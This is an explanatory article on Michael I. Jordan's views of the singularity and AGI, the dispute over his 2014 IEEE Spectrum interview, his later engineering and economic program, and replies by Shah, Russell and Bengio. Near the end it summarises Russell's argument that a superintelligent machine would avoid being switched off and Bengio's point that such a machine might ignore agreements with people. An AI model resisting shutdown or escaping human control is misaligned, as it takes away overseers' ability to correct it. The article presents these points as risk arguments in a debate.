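# Michael I. Jordan on the singularity: the 2014 interview, his later case, and the replies

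## What did Jordan say about the singularity in 2014, and was he misrepresented?

Michael I. Jordan, born in 1956, is an American researcher in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following handwritten rules. He is a professor in both the computer science and statistics departments at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1980s he studied in San Diego under David Rumelhart, a pioneer of neural networks, and developed an early kind of recurrent network. He later trained several well-known AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, who was his doctoral student, and Yoshua Bengio, who was his postdoc.

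Much of Jordan's technical work concerns inference under uncertainty. Answering a statistical question exactly, such as which hidden causes best explain a set of data, often takes too much computation to be practical. Variational inference, which he helped to develop in the 1990s, instead uses optimization to search a family of simpler answers for the one closest to the exact answer. The BBVA Foundation's *Anil Jain y Michael I. Jordan* (2025), which announced a prize he shared, calls the technique a core component of deep learning applications such as ChatGPT. In 2016 the academic search engine Semantic Scholar ranked him the most influential computer scientist in the world, according to EdTech Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Spotlights Academia’s Dominant Player* (2016), which took the story from the journal *Science*.

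So his opinion of the singularity carried some weight when the journalist Lee Gomes asked for it in an interview on 3 October 2014 for *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The interview appeared as *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (2014); a French notice of it, *Intelligence artificielle, machine learning, big data ... et leurs limites*, gives the publication date as 20 October. Only four short answers, near the end, are about the singularity.

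### The idea Gomes was asking about

The singularity is a supposed point at which machines that improve themselves change the world faster than people can follow or foresee. The usual argument for it comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

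Good's word was "ultraintelligent". The usual word now is superintelligence, meaning a machine that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

The term "singularity" spread largely because of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) chose it because he expected a point where "our models must be discarded". Once something smarter than people drives progress, he argued, people can no longer forecast by extending past trends. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes to it, including computer networks and biologically improved humans, though most of the argument since then has been about machines.

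The subject was in the news in October 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July and in the United States in September. He argued that a superintelligent machine would be very hard to control and might take over the world to achieve whatever goal it had. In August Elon Musk had publicly agreed with the book, calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

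### The four answers

Gomes began by asking whether Jordan's opinion of someone in Silicon Valley would go up or down if they told him they were a big believer in the singularity. Jordan replied that, luckily, he never ran into such people. When Gomes objected ("Oh, come on"), Jordan repeated it and added that he lived "in an intellectual shell of engineers and mathematicians". "Luckily" is about the sharpest word in the passage, but the remark about the shell softens it a little, since Jordan is admitting that he has not met the people he is being asked to judge.

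Jordan said that if he met someone who believed in the singularity, he would take off his "academic hat", think about the next few decades as any human being might, and be "entertained just like when I read science fiction". He said the idea did not inform any of his academic work.

Gomes asked again what Jordan thought of the singularity, given what he knew academically. Jordan's understanding was that it is "not an academic discipline". He described it as partly philosophy, about how societies and individuals change, and partly literature, like science fiction, that thinks through the consequences of a change in technology. "But they don't produce algorithmic ideas as far as I can tell," he said, because he never saw any that would inform people about how to make technological progress. Gomes then changed the subject.

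Jordan makes four claims here, and they are easier to assess separately because each would need quite different evidence to show it right or wrong.

Jordan hedges his claim that the singularity is not an academic discipline with "my understanding is", and as a description of 2014 the claim seems fair. No department taught the subject, and the people who studied it had no agreed method for settling disputes. Academics had written about it, though. Vinge presented his essay at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center, and Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book. Good based his article partly on talks he gave in January 1963 at a meeting of the IEEE, whose magazine interviewed Jordan in 2014. Jordan does not deny that a question can be worth a scholar's time without having its own discipline.

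Vinge and Good, who originated the idea of the singularity, would mostly grant that it is partly philosophy and partly literature. Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers "felt the first concrete impact", because they were trying to write detailed stories about future technology and kept running into a wall. Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made his point, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Jordan also places the idea in fiction, but he was content to enjoy it there, while Good wanted to bring it out. One reader of the interview, the machine-learning blogger daemonmaker (2014), did not take "philosophy" as an insult. He wrote that he enjoyed philosophy, and that people could still argue soundly about the singularity even though its crowd did seem to contain more than its share of crackpots.

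The claim about algorithmic ideas is the most interesting of the four, and Jordan hedges it twice, by saying "as far as I can tell" and by saying that he never sees any. He is reporting only what has reached him inside the shell. Good wrote that he would offer no blueprint, but most of his article is about how a thinking machine might work. He expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network, to learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and to run an enormous number of operations in parallel. He also spent many pages on a theory of how groups of neurons store meanings. None of this is an algorithm that an engineer could run, but it is a good deal closer to engineering than Jordan's description suggests. Vinge's essay proposes research projects, such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and decision-support programs that both give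 guidance to the user and take it, but these are not algorithms either. The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on any of this material. Good makes it in a few sentences that contain no technique, so Jordan is right about the core idea.

Jordan's test is whether an idea helps people make technological progress, but Good and Vinge were mainly predicting what would happen if progress went far enough. A geologist can correctly predict that a dam will flood a valley without helping anyone build the dam. The lack of algorithms in singularity writing gives a machine-learning researcher a good reason to ignore it at work but almost no reason to think the forecast false, and Jordan never says that it does.

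The last claim, that none of this informs his academic work, is about himself, and there is no reason to doubt it. But it isn't evidence of a low opinion of the singularity, because he went on to say much the same about two subjects he respected. Gomes next asked about P versus NP, the famous problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Jordan called it a "very important and interesting intellectual question" that nevertheless did not inform much of what he worked on. A moment later he said that quantum computing was real and interesting but had no real impact on his research either. He clearly ranked the singularity below both subjects, since he was "entertained" by it and found them "interesting", but the evidence for that lower rank is his comparison of it with fiction.

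### A slow accumulation

A little later Gomes asked whether a machine would pass the Turing test in Jordan's lifetime. A machine passes if a person who questions it in writing cannot tell it from a human being. Jordan's answer has more bearing on the singularity than anything he said under that heading, because it includes a prediction. He expected "a slow accumulation of capabilities" in speech, vision, language and other areas. He said there would probably never be a single moment when people would want to announce, "There is now a new intelligent entity in the universe." Passing the Turing test would be a media event, he said, like Groundhog Day. He added that intelligence did not have to sit in one entity, and that he and everyone else were already noticing the infrastructure around them become more intelligent.

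Vinge had imagined something similar. He wrote that if networks spread into enough everyday devices, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". Both he and Jordan placed intelligence in the surroundings as well as in a single machine, but they differed on whether it would emerge suddenly.

It is hard to say how deep the disagreement goes. When Gomes asked Jordan whether by "intelligent" he just meant "useful", Jordan said yes. Usefulness comes in degrees, and there is rarely a single moment when something becomes useful, so his prediction follows partly from his definition. Gradual progress could also still lead to rapid change later. Good's argument starts only once machines are better than people at designing machines, and abilities might build up gradually for decades before they reach that level. Jordan's answer does count against the idea that a machine will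 suddenly become intelligent, but whether it counts against an intelligence explosion depends on what happens when machines design machines, which he does not discuss.

In the 2014 interview, Jordan gave no probability or date for the singularity. He did not argue that superintelligence was impossible or that it would be safe, and he did not mention Bostrom, whose book had been on sale in America for about a month. He never used the word "singularity" in the published text, where it appears only in Gomes's words and in the heading over the passage. Gomes never asked him outright whether the singularity would happen. By 2025 Jordan had come closer to judging whether it was to be feared, when the BBVA Foundation quoted him as saying that it was "kind of science fiction" to think that robots would take over and replace humans. In 2014 he had used science fiction as a comparison for how he would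 enjoy such a conversation, rather than to judge the event itself.

### What he did call hype

In the 2014 interview, Jordan complained at length about exaggeration, but about three subjects other than the singularity. Reports that he dismissed the singularity as hype wrongly combine those complaints with his separate remarks about it.

One was deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Jordan called it largely a rebranding of an idea from the 1980s and before. It annoyed him that people kept crediting it to an understanding of the brain, a claim he called "patently false". The most successful method, backpropagation, sends a signal backwards through the layers to adjust the network's parameters, and he thought it pretty clear that brains don't do this. Another was computer vision, where press stories suggested that machines could now see as well as people. He said machines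 could name an object in a picture but were far from handling a cluttered scene, or judging what would happen if someone sat on something in it.

His fullest complaint was about big data, and it was a statistical one. Picture a database with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. An analyst who hunts for combinations of facts that predict heart attacks has a number of hypotheses that grows exponentially with the number of columns. Even twenty yes-or-no columns, each of which a pattern may require, forbid or ignore, allow 3^20 patterns, or about 3.5 billion. Test that many against a few thousand people and some will fit perfectly by luck. Jordan compared it to billions of monkeys typing, one of whom will produce Shakespeare. He wanted error bars, a stated range of uncertainty, around every prediction, and said that much of the machine-learning literature lacked them.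 Without them he foresaw a "big-data winter" within two to five years, in which disappointed backers would withdraw their money. (How these technical judgments have aged is a separate matter.)

In that warning, he defined hype as "assertions not based on an understanding of what the real problems are" or of how many decades the solutions will take. Nobody asked him whether the singularity fit that definition, though perhaps he would have said it did.

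### The quarrel over the headline

On 22 October, two days after publication, Jordan objected in a post on the blog of Berkeley's AMP Lab, titled "Big Data, Hype, the Media and Other Provocative Words to Put in a Title". This account of his complaint relies on descriptions by people who read the post, mainly a blogger and Gomes.

The blogger, daemonmaker, added a note to his own article on 23 October. He reported that Jordan believed the magazine had deliberately distorted his perspective, with a title and arguably an introduction that implied much stronger claims than the interview contained. The clearest case concerned the collection of large data sets. Daemonmaker had gathered from the interview that Jordan opposed it entirely, but in his reply Jordan argued that it could be good because it could help develop principles the field still lacked.

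Comparing the introduction with the interview gives Jordan some support. Gomes opens by saying that the eager adoption of big data is "likely" to bring analytical catastrophes comparable to a national epidemic of collapsing bridges. Jordan said only that bridges would fall if people built thousands of them without any science, and he added that there was in some sense nothing wrong with the present experimenting. The introduction calls brain-inspired chips a "faith-based undertaking likely to prove a fool's errand". Jordan did use the word "faith", but otherwise said only that there was no clear reason to expect the hope to come true. The words "delusions" and "boondoggles", in the headline and the line beneath it, are not his.

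The introduction's stronger wording spread quickly. On the technology site Slashdot, agent elevator (2014), in *Machine Learning Expert Michael Jordan On the Delusions of Big Data*, copied its claims about bridges, chips and vision almost word for word and presented them as what Jordan was "basically saying". Some readers on the bulletin board attached to Boing Boing's *Mercilessly pricking the bubbles of AI, Big Data, machine learning* (2014) saw the problem at once. One with a background in AI had been annoyed by the headline and was glad to find it misleading. Another compared the case with genomics, saying that specialists' caution about the Human Genome Project was typically distorted into a confession that it was a waste of time.

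Gomes gave his account in the comments on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, where a contributor named Bob had cited the affair as another example of inaccurate journalism. Gomes said that he had recorded the interview, transcribed and edited it, and sent the transcript to Jordan, as they had agreed, and that Jordan returned it with a few minor corrections. By his account, Jordan had seen and approved everything except the headline, which an editor at the magazine wrote, and the introduction, which Gomes wrote. Gomes said neither he nor the editor had thought Jordan would mind. He would happily have shown Jordan both, he said, and changing "a word or two" would have prevented the whole mess. He also quoted Jordan's post as conceding that the core of the article was "actually me in my own words".

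Readers of that blog disagreed. One, Fernando, read the interview and found no glaring difference between the title and the text. He thought Jordan was being unfair and was essentially complaining that he had meant something other than what he said. Another advised people to ignore the interviewer's attempts to lead Jordan and read only the answers, which this reader thought were very good. A third blamed Jordan more after learning that he had approved the draft. Gelman added a postscript to Bob's post saying that the story was perhaps not so clear, and wrote further down that Jordan and Gomes both seemed reasonable to him.

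Jordan's complaint about how the interview presented his views on big data was fair as to emphasis but weak as to accuracy. It is hard to see what he could complain about on the singularity. Neither the headline nor the introduction mentions it, and Gomes didn't rely on it when he defended the headline, citing six of Jordan's other statements and the predicted big-data winter. According to Gomes, Jordan checked the text that included his four answers on the singularity, and nobody in these exchanges suggests that they misquote him, so readers can take the words as his.

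Some doubt remains about how the interview framed Jordan's answers. The heading above the passage, "How Not to Talk About the Singularity", sounds like a rebuke, but nothing in his answers tells anyone how to talk about it. Gomes said that Jordan approved everything except the headline and the introduction. Taken literally, that includes this heading, though Gomes may not have had it in mind. The opening question also pushed Jordan to judge believers in the singularity, and he spent half of his answers avoiding it. When a reader asked for the tape, Gomes declined, saying that the published transcript "barely covered half of what we talked about". If Jordan gave reasons for thinking an intelligence explosion likely or unlikely, they may be in the unpublished part.

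## What does Jordan think AI research should be about instead?

In the 2014 interview, Jordan gave almost no argument for ignoring the singularity, beyond saying that it brought him no algorithmic ideas. He gave one in April 2018 in a Medium essay, *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, which the *Harvard Data Science Review* republished in 2019 with commentaries by other academics. The essay is about the ambition underlying the singularity, to build a machine with human-like intelligence. Jordan opens with a medical story to explain why he thinks this is a poor goal to organize a whole field around, though he does not tell people to give it up.

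### The ultrasound

About fourteen years earlier, an ultrasound of his pregnant wife showed white spots around the heart of the fetus. The geneticist in the room told the couple that such spots were markers for Down syndrome and that their risk had gone up to 1 in 20. An amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would show whether the fetus had the condition, but it carried a risk of roughly 1 in 300 of killing the fetus. On those figures, testing 300 women in the same position would find about 15 cases of Down syndrome and kill about one fetus.

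Jordan looked for the source of the 1 in 20. Researchers in Britain had established the link about a decade before, using an imaging machine with a lower resolution. He concluded that the spots were probably false positives that the older machine would never have shown. When he told the geneticist, she said that this explained why diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived. The couple decided against the amniocentesis and had a healthy daughter.

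Even a modest change in the machine can make the risk figure badly wrong. A risk of 1 in 20 means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose, for illustration, that the sharper machine shows spots in ten times as many healthy fetuses as the old one did, but in no more of the affected ones. The odds drop to 1 to 190, and the risk to 1 in 191. At that risk, 300 amniocenteses would find one or two cases and still cause the loss of one fetus. Jordan did his own rough calculation and became convinced that many thousands of people around the world had received the same diagnosis on the same day, and that some babies had died needlessly.

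The geneticist read the scan correctly and quoted a real study. But nothing connected the study's result to the machine that had produced it, so nobody noticed when the result stopped applying. Database researchers call a record of where and how data originated "provenance", and Jordan thinks a medical system that moves statistics between countries and decades has to keep such a record. A machine with human-like intelligence, given the same scan and study, would most likely have told the couple 1 in 20 as well.

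The story is better evidence of what went wrong than of how to fix it, because Jordan caught the error himself, using only human intelligence. A machine in every clinic that checked as persistently as he did might have caught it everywhere. Jordan grants that a trained person could sort out such problems case by case, but says he wants a system that doesn't depend on that.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

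Jordan complains that the label "AI" covers several different projects. He calls the original one, building a machine with human-like intelligence, "human-imitative AI". Intelligence augmentation means computing that extends what people can do. For example, a search engine adds to a person's memory, and a translation program lets them talk to more people. Intelligent infrastructure means networks of data, computing and devices that support people's lives, as in transport or medicine. The system that failed his family belongs under infrastructure. The Computing Community Consortium (2018), an American body that promotes computing research, highlighted his warning that public talk about AI can make people overlook everything except the imitation of humans.

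Jordan also objects to how the field got its name. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s partly to set himself apart from Norbert Wiener, whose cybernetics was the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Michael I. Jordan*, a 2020 interview, Jordan said that cybernetics had already contained everything the field was now talking about. He thought McCarthy's name was great for the movies but terrible for a sober discipline.

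His central claim is that success in human-imitative AI is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for solving the problems of augmentation and infrastructure. He does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are already building very large systems that use data from many individuals to make decisions about health, transport and money.
2. When these systems do harm, the usual cause is the way their parts fit together, including where the data came from, how uncertain it is and what each participant stands to gain.
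3. Human-like intelligence in one of the parts does not repair the fit, so it is not sufficient.
4. Civil and chemical engineers learned to build bridges and factories without first building an artificial bricklayer or an artificial chemist, so it is not necessary either.
5. Researchers should therefore work on these systems directly, as a new branch of engineering, instead of waiting for human-imitative AI to deliver them.

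Jordan's example for the third step is the self-driving car. Even if each car drove as well as a person, somebody would still have to design the transport system. He expects a good one to look more like air-traffic control than today's roads full of inattentive drivers.

The history in the fourth step is right, but it shows only that chemical engineers could succeed without an artificial chemist, not how much one would have helped. Nobody in 1920 could have built one, so they never had to choose between that and building factories. The third step is strong for single skills such as seeing or driving, but much weaker for a machine that could do everything an engineer does, since engineers repair badly designed systems.

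Jordan anticipated the objection that an AI would correct human failings as well as imitate human strengths, and would scale up to problems of any size. He answered that this was the realm of science fiction and should not be the main strategy. This time he was using the comparison with fiction to argue against building a research field around an idea. That was sensible advice to researchers in 2018, because the medical systems existed and the artificial engineer did not. But it is no reason to think that the artificial engineer would never be built.

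### Grosz and Hanson reply

The Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz mostly took Jordan's side in the journal. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article*, agreed that the field needed an engineering discipline and that too many people had failed to separate basic understanding from engineering. She thought he had left out an important lesson from history and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge, both of which should shape the discipline he wanted. She did not suggest that the field go back to imitating humans. Jordan's rejoinder, *Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics*, put much more emphasis on markets, which he had raised only late in the original essay.

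Stephen José Hanson, a brain scientist at Rutgers University, disagreed more sharply. He called his rebuttal *AI: Nope, the revolution is here*, and he debated Jordan in person in June 2021, in a conversation published as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson recalled stopping at a Google poster at a conference around 2017. He said the researchers had phenomenal results in machine translation, but when he asked how they dealt with syntax, they said they didn't know much about it and weren't really working with a linguist. Jordan replied that he thought this would not be very successful in the real world. "But it has!" said Hanson, and pointed out that people were using it. Jordan then turned to the companies whose business models he admired.

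Hanson won that exchange. He argued more broadly that deep learning has emergent properties, which nobody could predict from the statistics that go into it, and that something important was happening whether or not anyone understood it. But he was not predicting a singularity. He did not believe that a network with trillions of weights would suddenly become intelligent, he expected another backlash against neural networks, and he found the ignorance at the Google poster frightening. He and Jordan agreed that the designs were ad hoc, but disagreed about whether something that works without principles counts as a revolution. Jordan admitted that the inner workings of these networks did not interest him much.

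In the same conversation Jordan attacked a slogan he attributed to the head of the AI company DeepMind, which was to solve intelligence first and then let it solve the other problems. He asked the audience to imagine chemical engineers waiting for intelligence before they built a factory. He called DeepMind's game-playing programs a parlour trick, but praised its work on protein folding as a real contribution to knowledge. When Hanson asked whether it still annoyed him to call that work AI, Jordan said that it wasn't AI at all, but optimization and biological knowledge combined through good engineering. He may be right, since DeepMind built the program for one problem. But his claim becomes rather hard to disprove when he counts the result he admired most as a success for the other approach, even though it came from a company that set out to solve intelligence.

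### From systems to markets

After the essay, Jordan's positive case became increasingly economic. *How AI Fails Us*, which he co-wrote with Siddarth, Acemoglu and others, calls the dominant vision of AI "both unproductive and dangerous". Jordan and his co-writers feared that power and decision-making would be concentrated in an engineering elite. They also argued that intelligence is social and that the dominant vision wrongly treats it as autonomous.

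That last idea is central to Jordan's fullest statement of his views, *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025). He argues that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, looks like a single human-like entity but can be understood just as well as a collective. It contains the opinions, phrases and creative work of a vast number of people, and where they agree, it turns their agreement into useful abstractions. He thinks it is as reasonable to compare the model to a culture as to a person.

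Jordan uses ducks to explain what he means by social intelligence. In a May 2026 podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, he described a lake with twice as much grain on the left side as on the right. A duck that maximized its own expected meal without considering the others would always go left, but real ducks go left about two thirds of the time. If there were 90 ducks, with 200 grains on the left and 100 on the right, and all of them went left, each would get about two grains and the other hundred would go uneaten. If 60 went left and 30 went right, each would get a little over three, and none could do better by switching, which economists call an equilibrium. A researcher who studied one duck at a time would not see why it sometimes goes right.

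If a language model is a collective, the people in it have reason to complain. Jordan says that people had an unspoken bargain with search engines, which used their pages for free and sent them visitors in return. A language model answers the question itself, so the visitors stop coming. He would like markets that pay contributors. His example is United Masters, a company that connects musicians with listeners and with brands that need songs, and pays the artist when a brand takes one. He reports that it has signed over 1.5 million musicians, though that figure does not show how much they earn. He also discloses that he sits on its board and advised on the design.

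His more rigorous example concerns a buyer who has to test products from suppliers who know more about them than the buyer does. On the podcast he described a regulator that tests drugs and wants few useless ones to get through. But drug companies want money, and if a billion people might take a drug, its maker profits once it passes, whether or not it works.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a trial costs the company $10 million, a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and approval is worth $1 billion. A company that knows its drug is useless still expects 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, from a $10 million trial. It will keep submitting useless drugs, and a regulator who holds the error rate at 5% may still fill the market with them.

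The remedy is a contract, which here means a menu of options, each with its own costs to the supplier and its own rewards if the evidence comes out well. Jordan, Stephen Bates and two colleagues proved that such a contract leaves nothing to gain from a bad product if and only if its options can be written as e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 when the product is worthless. In the drug example it is the payout for each dollar the company puts at risk:

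average of (payout ÷ cost), if the drug is useless, ≤ 1

If approval is worth $1 billion, the payout is 100 times the cost. A drug that doesn't work is approved 5% of the time, so its average payout is 5 times the cost, and the contract fails. If the regulator could limit the value of approval to $100 million, the average payout would be half the cost, and a company would expect to lose $5 million on every drug that doesn't work. With that limit, if a drug that works passes 80% of the time, a company would expect to profit only if it believes its drug has a better than 1 in 15 chance of working. The regulator doesn't need to find out what the company knows, because the company uses that knowledge to decide whether to go ahead.

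A real regulator would need to know roughly what approval is worth and have some power to change it, and both are hard to get. Still, this is a good example of what Jordan found missing from writing about the singularity, because it is an algorithmic idea that comes with a theorem and that someone could try to use.

The 2025 paper also comes close to solving the ultrasound problem. Jordan and his colleagues wanted to know whether proteins with a certain property, which he describes as quantum fluctuations, were more likely to be active in the cell. Laboratories had measured too few protein structures to tell, so they used the 200 million structures predicted by AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The resulting estimate had very narrow error bars that were far from the true value. AlphaFold's predictions were accurate on the whole, but it had probably seen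 few proteins of this kind in training and gave no warning of that.

Their method, prediction-powered inference, combines a large set of predictions with a small set of real measurements. In the simplest case, a researcher averages the predictions, calculates their average error on the measured examples, and shifts the average to correct for it. The error bars must also account for uncertainty in the correction. A hospital with a new scanner could do something similar by following up some of its own patients and correcting the old British figure. It would need to notice that the scanner had changed, which is why Jordan also wants provenance.

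Jordan acknowledges that the discipline he wants is not fully worked out. He writes that "we are winging it," since AI has no equivalent of Maxwell's equations, which guided electrical engineers.

### AGI, safety and science fiction

While this program grew, Jordan also began to say how far away he thought human-like machines were. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he put AI's dreams and aspirations "500 years from now" and compared those who held them to ancient Greeks wishing they could visit the moon. His main reason was that he thought neuroscientists would take centuries to understand the brain. That supports his estimate only if engineers have to understand the brain before they can match it. Jordan had less reason than most to assume this, since in 2014 he had considered it patently false that deep learning rested on an understanding of the brain.

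He also predicted that programming a computer to understand natural language and hold a dialogue like the one he was having with Fridman "ain't gonna happen in our lifetime". He added that one could fake it by reusing sentences humans had already written. He offered no test for telling deep understanding from a good fake, so a fluent machine would not by itself prove him wrong, and it is hard to say what evidence would.

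Jordan rejected Elon Musk's hope of tying the brain deeply into a computer, which he said was not even for this century. He also said that Musk knew very little about AI and led people astray by talking about it. But he meant it kindly when he suggested that Musk might be something like an Edison.

By February 2025 Jordan no longer spoke of five centuries. He was speaking at a conference he co-chaired at the Polytechnique engineering school near Paris, shortly after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within years. AGI is a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Dawn's *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025) reports that Jordan dismissed claims that it was close as "hype and hysteria", but said that it "will happen someday, I don't say it won't". In the same speech, as quoted in HEC Paris'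 *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, he called it nonsense to plan to take all of humanity's knowledge for free, spend trillions turning it into AGI and so save the world.

On Machine Learning Street Talk in 2026, he called AGI "a PR term" that distorts research and confuses young people, and he called AI safety a buzzword. He does care about safety, but he describes it in other terms. The show headed one part of the conversation "Safety is a property of the whole system", which fairly summarizes his view. His example was aviation, where he credited autopilots, with a human ready to step in, for making crashes rare. He also did not think people needed to understand the inside of a neural network. If a bank's program refuses someone a loan, a diagram of its circuits is of little use to them. It would help more to see fifty similar applicants, some of whom got the loan, and work out what to change.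 Such comparisons work well for a program that keeps giving the same kind of answer, but they are less reassuring about a system that might behave differently once it has the chance to, which is the case that worries many safety researchers.

Much of this would have fitted into the 2014 interview. Jordan still wants error bars, still finds intelligence in networks of people and machines more than in any single entity, and still judges an idea by whether it helps someone build something. But while the singularity entertained him in 2014, he was "appalled" in 2026 by a public debate in which very rich companies promised superintelligence and eminent scientists predicted extinction.

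He has also come much closer to answering the question that Gomes never quite asked. He said on the podcast that he would hate to see robots take over but did not think it would happen, and that he worried more about the relationship between labor and capital. He said recursive self-improvement, in which machines build better versions of themselves, felt like a metaphor to him. People already work with recursive algorithms and with algorithms that improve, he said, and he didn't see that getting out of control. This opinion has very little argument behind it, because experience with today's algorithms is a poor guide to Good's case, in which machines have become better designers than people.

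Jordan later said of this line of thought, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." He was thinking of people in their twenties, who hear from the field's leaders that the technology will probably wipe out humanity, or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do. He called this demoralizing, and he may well be right. But if either forecast were true, it would be more useful to a 25-year-old choosing a career than to almost anyone else.

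## What have people who work on AI risk replied?

People who work on AI risk have often answered arguments like Jordan's, though rarely in reply to Jordan himself. No safety researcher seems to have replied directly to his 2014 remarks on the singularity. The blogger daemonmaker, a graduate student at a machine-learning lab in Montreal, wrote the closest thing to a reply a day after the remarks were published. He said that he wavered on the subject, and that he met many people in the field who thought "the singularity folks are just crackpots".

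Safety researchers had probably not replied to Jordan's interview by the time Luke Muehlhauser compiled a list of replies to critics. Muehlhauser would probably have noticed a reply, since he had recently stepped down as director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. His list, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015), covers more than a dozen critics who had published since Bostrom's book reached America in September 2014. Jordan's interview came out the next month, so it qualified, but the list includes his former student Andrew Ng and not him. Muehlhauser asked readers to point out replies he had missed, and none of those who commented mentioned one to Jordan.

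The list isn't exhaustive, and Muehlhauser wanted only replies that engaged with a specific critic in some detail. He noted the subjects in dispute beside most entries, and two of the most common were "timelines" and "malevolence confusion", the belief that the worry is about machines that hate people. The gap is not very surprising, because in 2014 Jordan gave no timeline for the singularity and said nothing about malevolent machines, which left little to rebut.

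### Shah's reply to the 2018 essay

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, replied directly to Jordan's 2018 essay in his weekly digest of research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, summarized the essay the month the essay appeared and added a paragraph of opinion.

He agreed with much of it. Although he worked on the risks of human-like AI himself, he thought the media overhyped them and wanted more faithful coverage. He also accepted that in the near future people would make progress on the systems Jordan cared about without trying to give them human intelligence.

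Shah objected to the claim that human-imitative AI would not be enough to build such systems. If people can build self-driving cars, he asked, why couldn't a machine as intelligent as they are build them in the same way? The objection is hard for Jordan to dismiss because he wants human engineers to found a new discipline. He must therefore think that human intelligence can eventually do that, and a machine that had all of it could do so too.

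Jordan could answer that the world already had plenty of human intelligence in 2018 and still lacked the discipline. An artificial engineer only as good as a human one would lack the same principles, work with the same poor records of where data came from, and have to persuade the same carmakers and cities to cooperate. Shah himself thought of a related answer, that nobody knows how to give an AI all the data that people have, but he wished Jordan had engaged with the question.

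That answer works if there is only one artificial engineer, but it is weaker if there are a great many. Yoshua Bengio, Jordan's former postdoc, now works on AI risk. His July 2024 reply to sceptics, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, points out that a company that had trained one AI able to do AI research could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it without a break. The same would apply to transport engineering. If a new discipline needed the work of 10,000 engineers for 30 years, 300,000 machines of equal ability could in principle do it in one year. Some of the work could not be hurried, since a safety trial that needs five years of accident records takes five years. Jordan would then be right that intelligence alone was not enough, but he would have greatly underestimated how much it helped.

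Shah found it hard to tell from the essay, but he suspected that the real disagreement was over how close human-imitative AI was, or how early it made sense to start thinking about its risks. He was probably right that they disagreed about how close it was, since two years later Jordan said AI's larger dreams were 500 years away.

Shah and Jordan also shared an interest in contracts. Shah's lead item that week was a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield that compared alignment to the economics of contracts. Just as nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, nobody can give an AI system a complete statement of what people want. Jordan's later work on contracts also starts from an agent whose interests differ from those of the people relying on it.

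### Replies to arguments like his

In October 2019 *IEEE Spectrum*, which had interviewed Jordan, published *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* by Stuart Russell, Jordan's colleague in Berkeley's computer science department and a co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Russell argues against the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Ng and several others, but does not name Jordan.

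Russell's main argument is about what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People cannot specify everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out. People can usually correct a faulty objective in a weak machine. A superintelligent machine would pursue the same objective on a global scale and, even without a survival instinct, would take steps to avoid being switched off, because a machine that is off cannot achieve anything. Russell's present-day example is social media, where algorithms designed to maximize clicks learned to manipulate what people want.

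Jordan should agree with much of this, especially since Russell calls the standard model "simply bad engineering". The drug regulator in Jordan's example makes a similar mistake by fixing an error rate without considering what companies stand to gain. Jordan's remedy is a contract that makes useless drugs unprofitable. But a contract works only if somebody can enforce it. Bengio argues that deals work only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and that this might not be true between people and a superintelligence. Jordan's theorem doesn't help against an agent strong enough to ignore the contract.

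Ng had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied with an analogy about timing. If astronomers detected a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he said, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take.

The asteroid argument applies less well to Jordan's 500 years. If human-like AI were certain to arrive in 2520 and preparing for it took a century, people could wait until 2420 to start. The case for starting now depends on not knowing the date, and Jordan gave no error bars for this prediction, although he wanted them around every prediction. Bengio relies on the same uncertainty. He argues that nobody can be sure one more trick on top of current methods won't be enough, and that laws and treaties can take decades.

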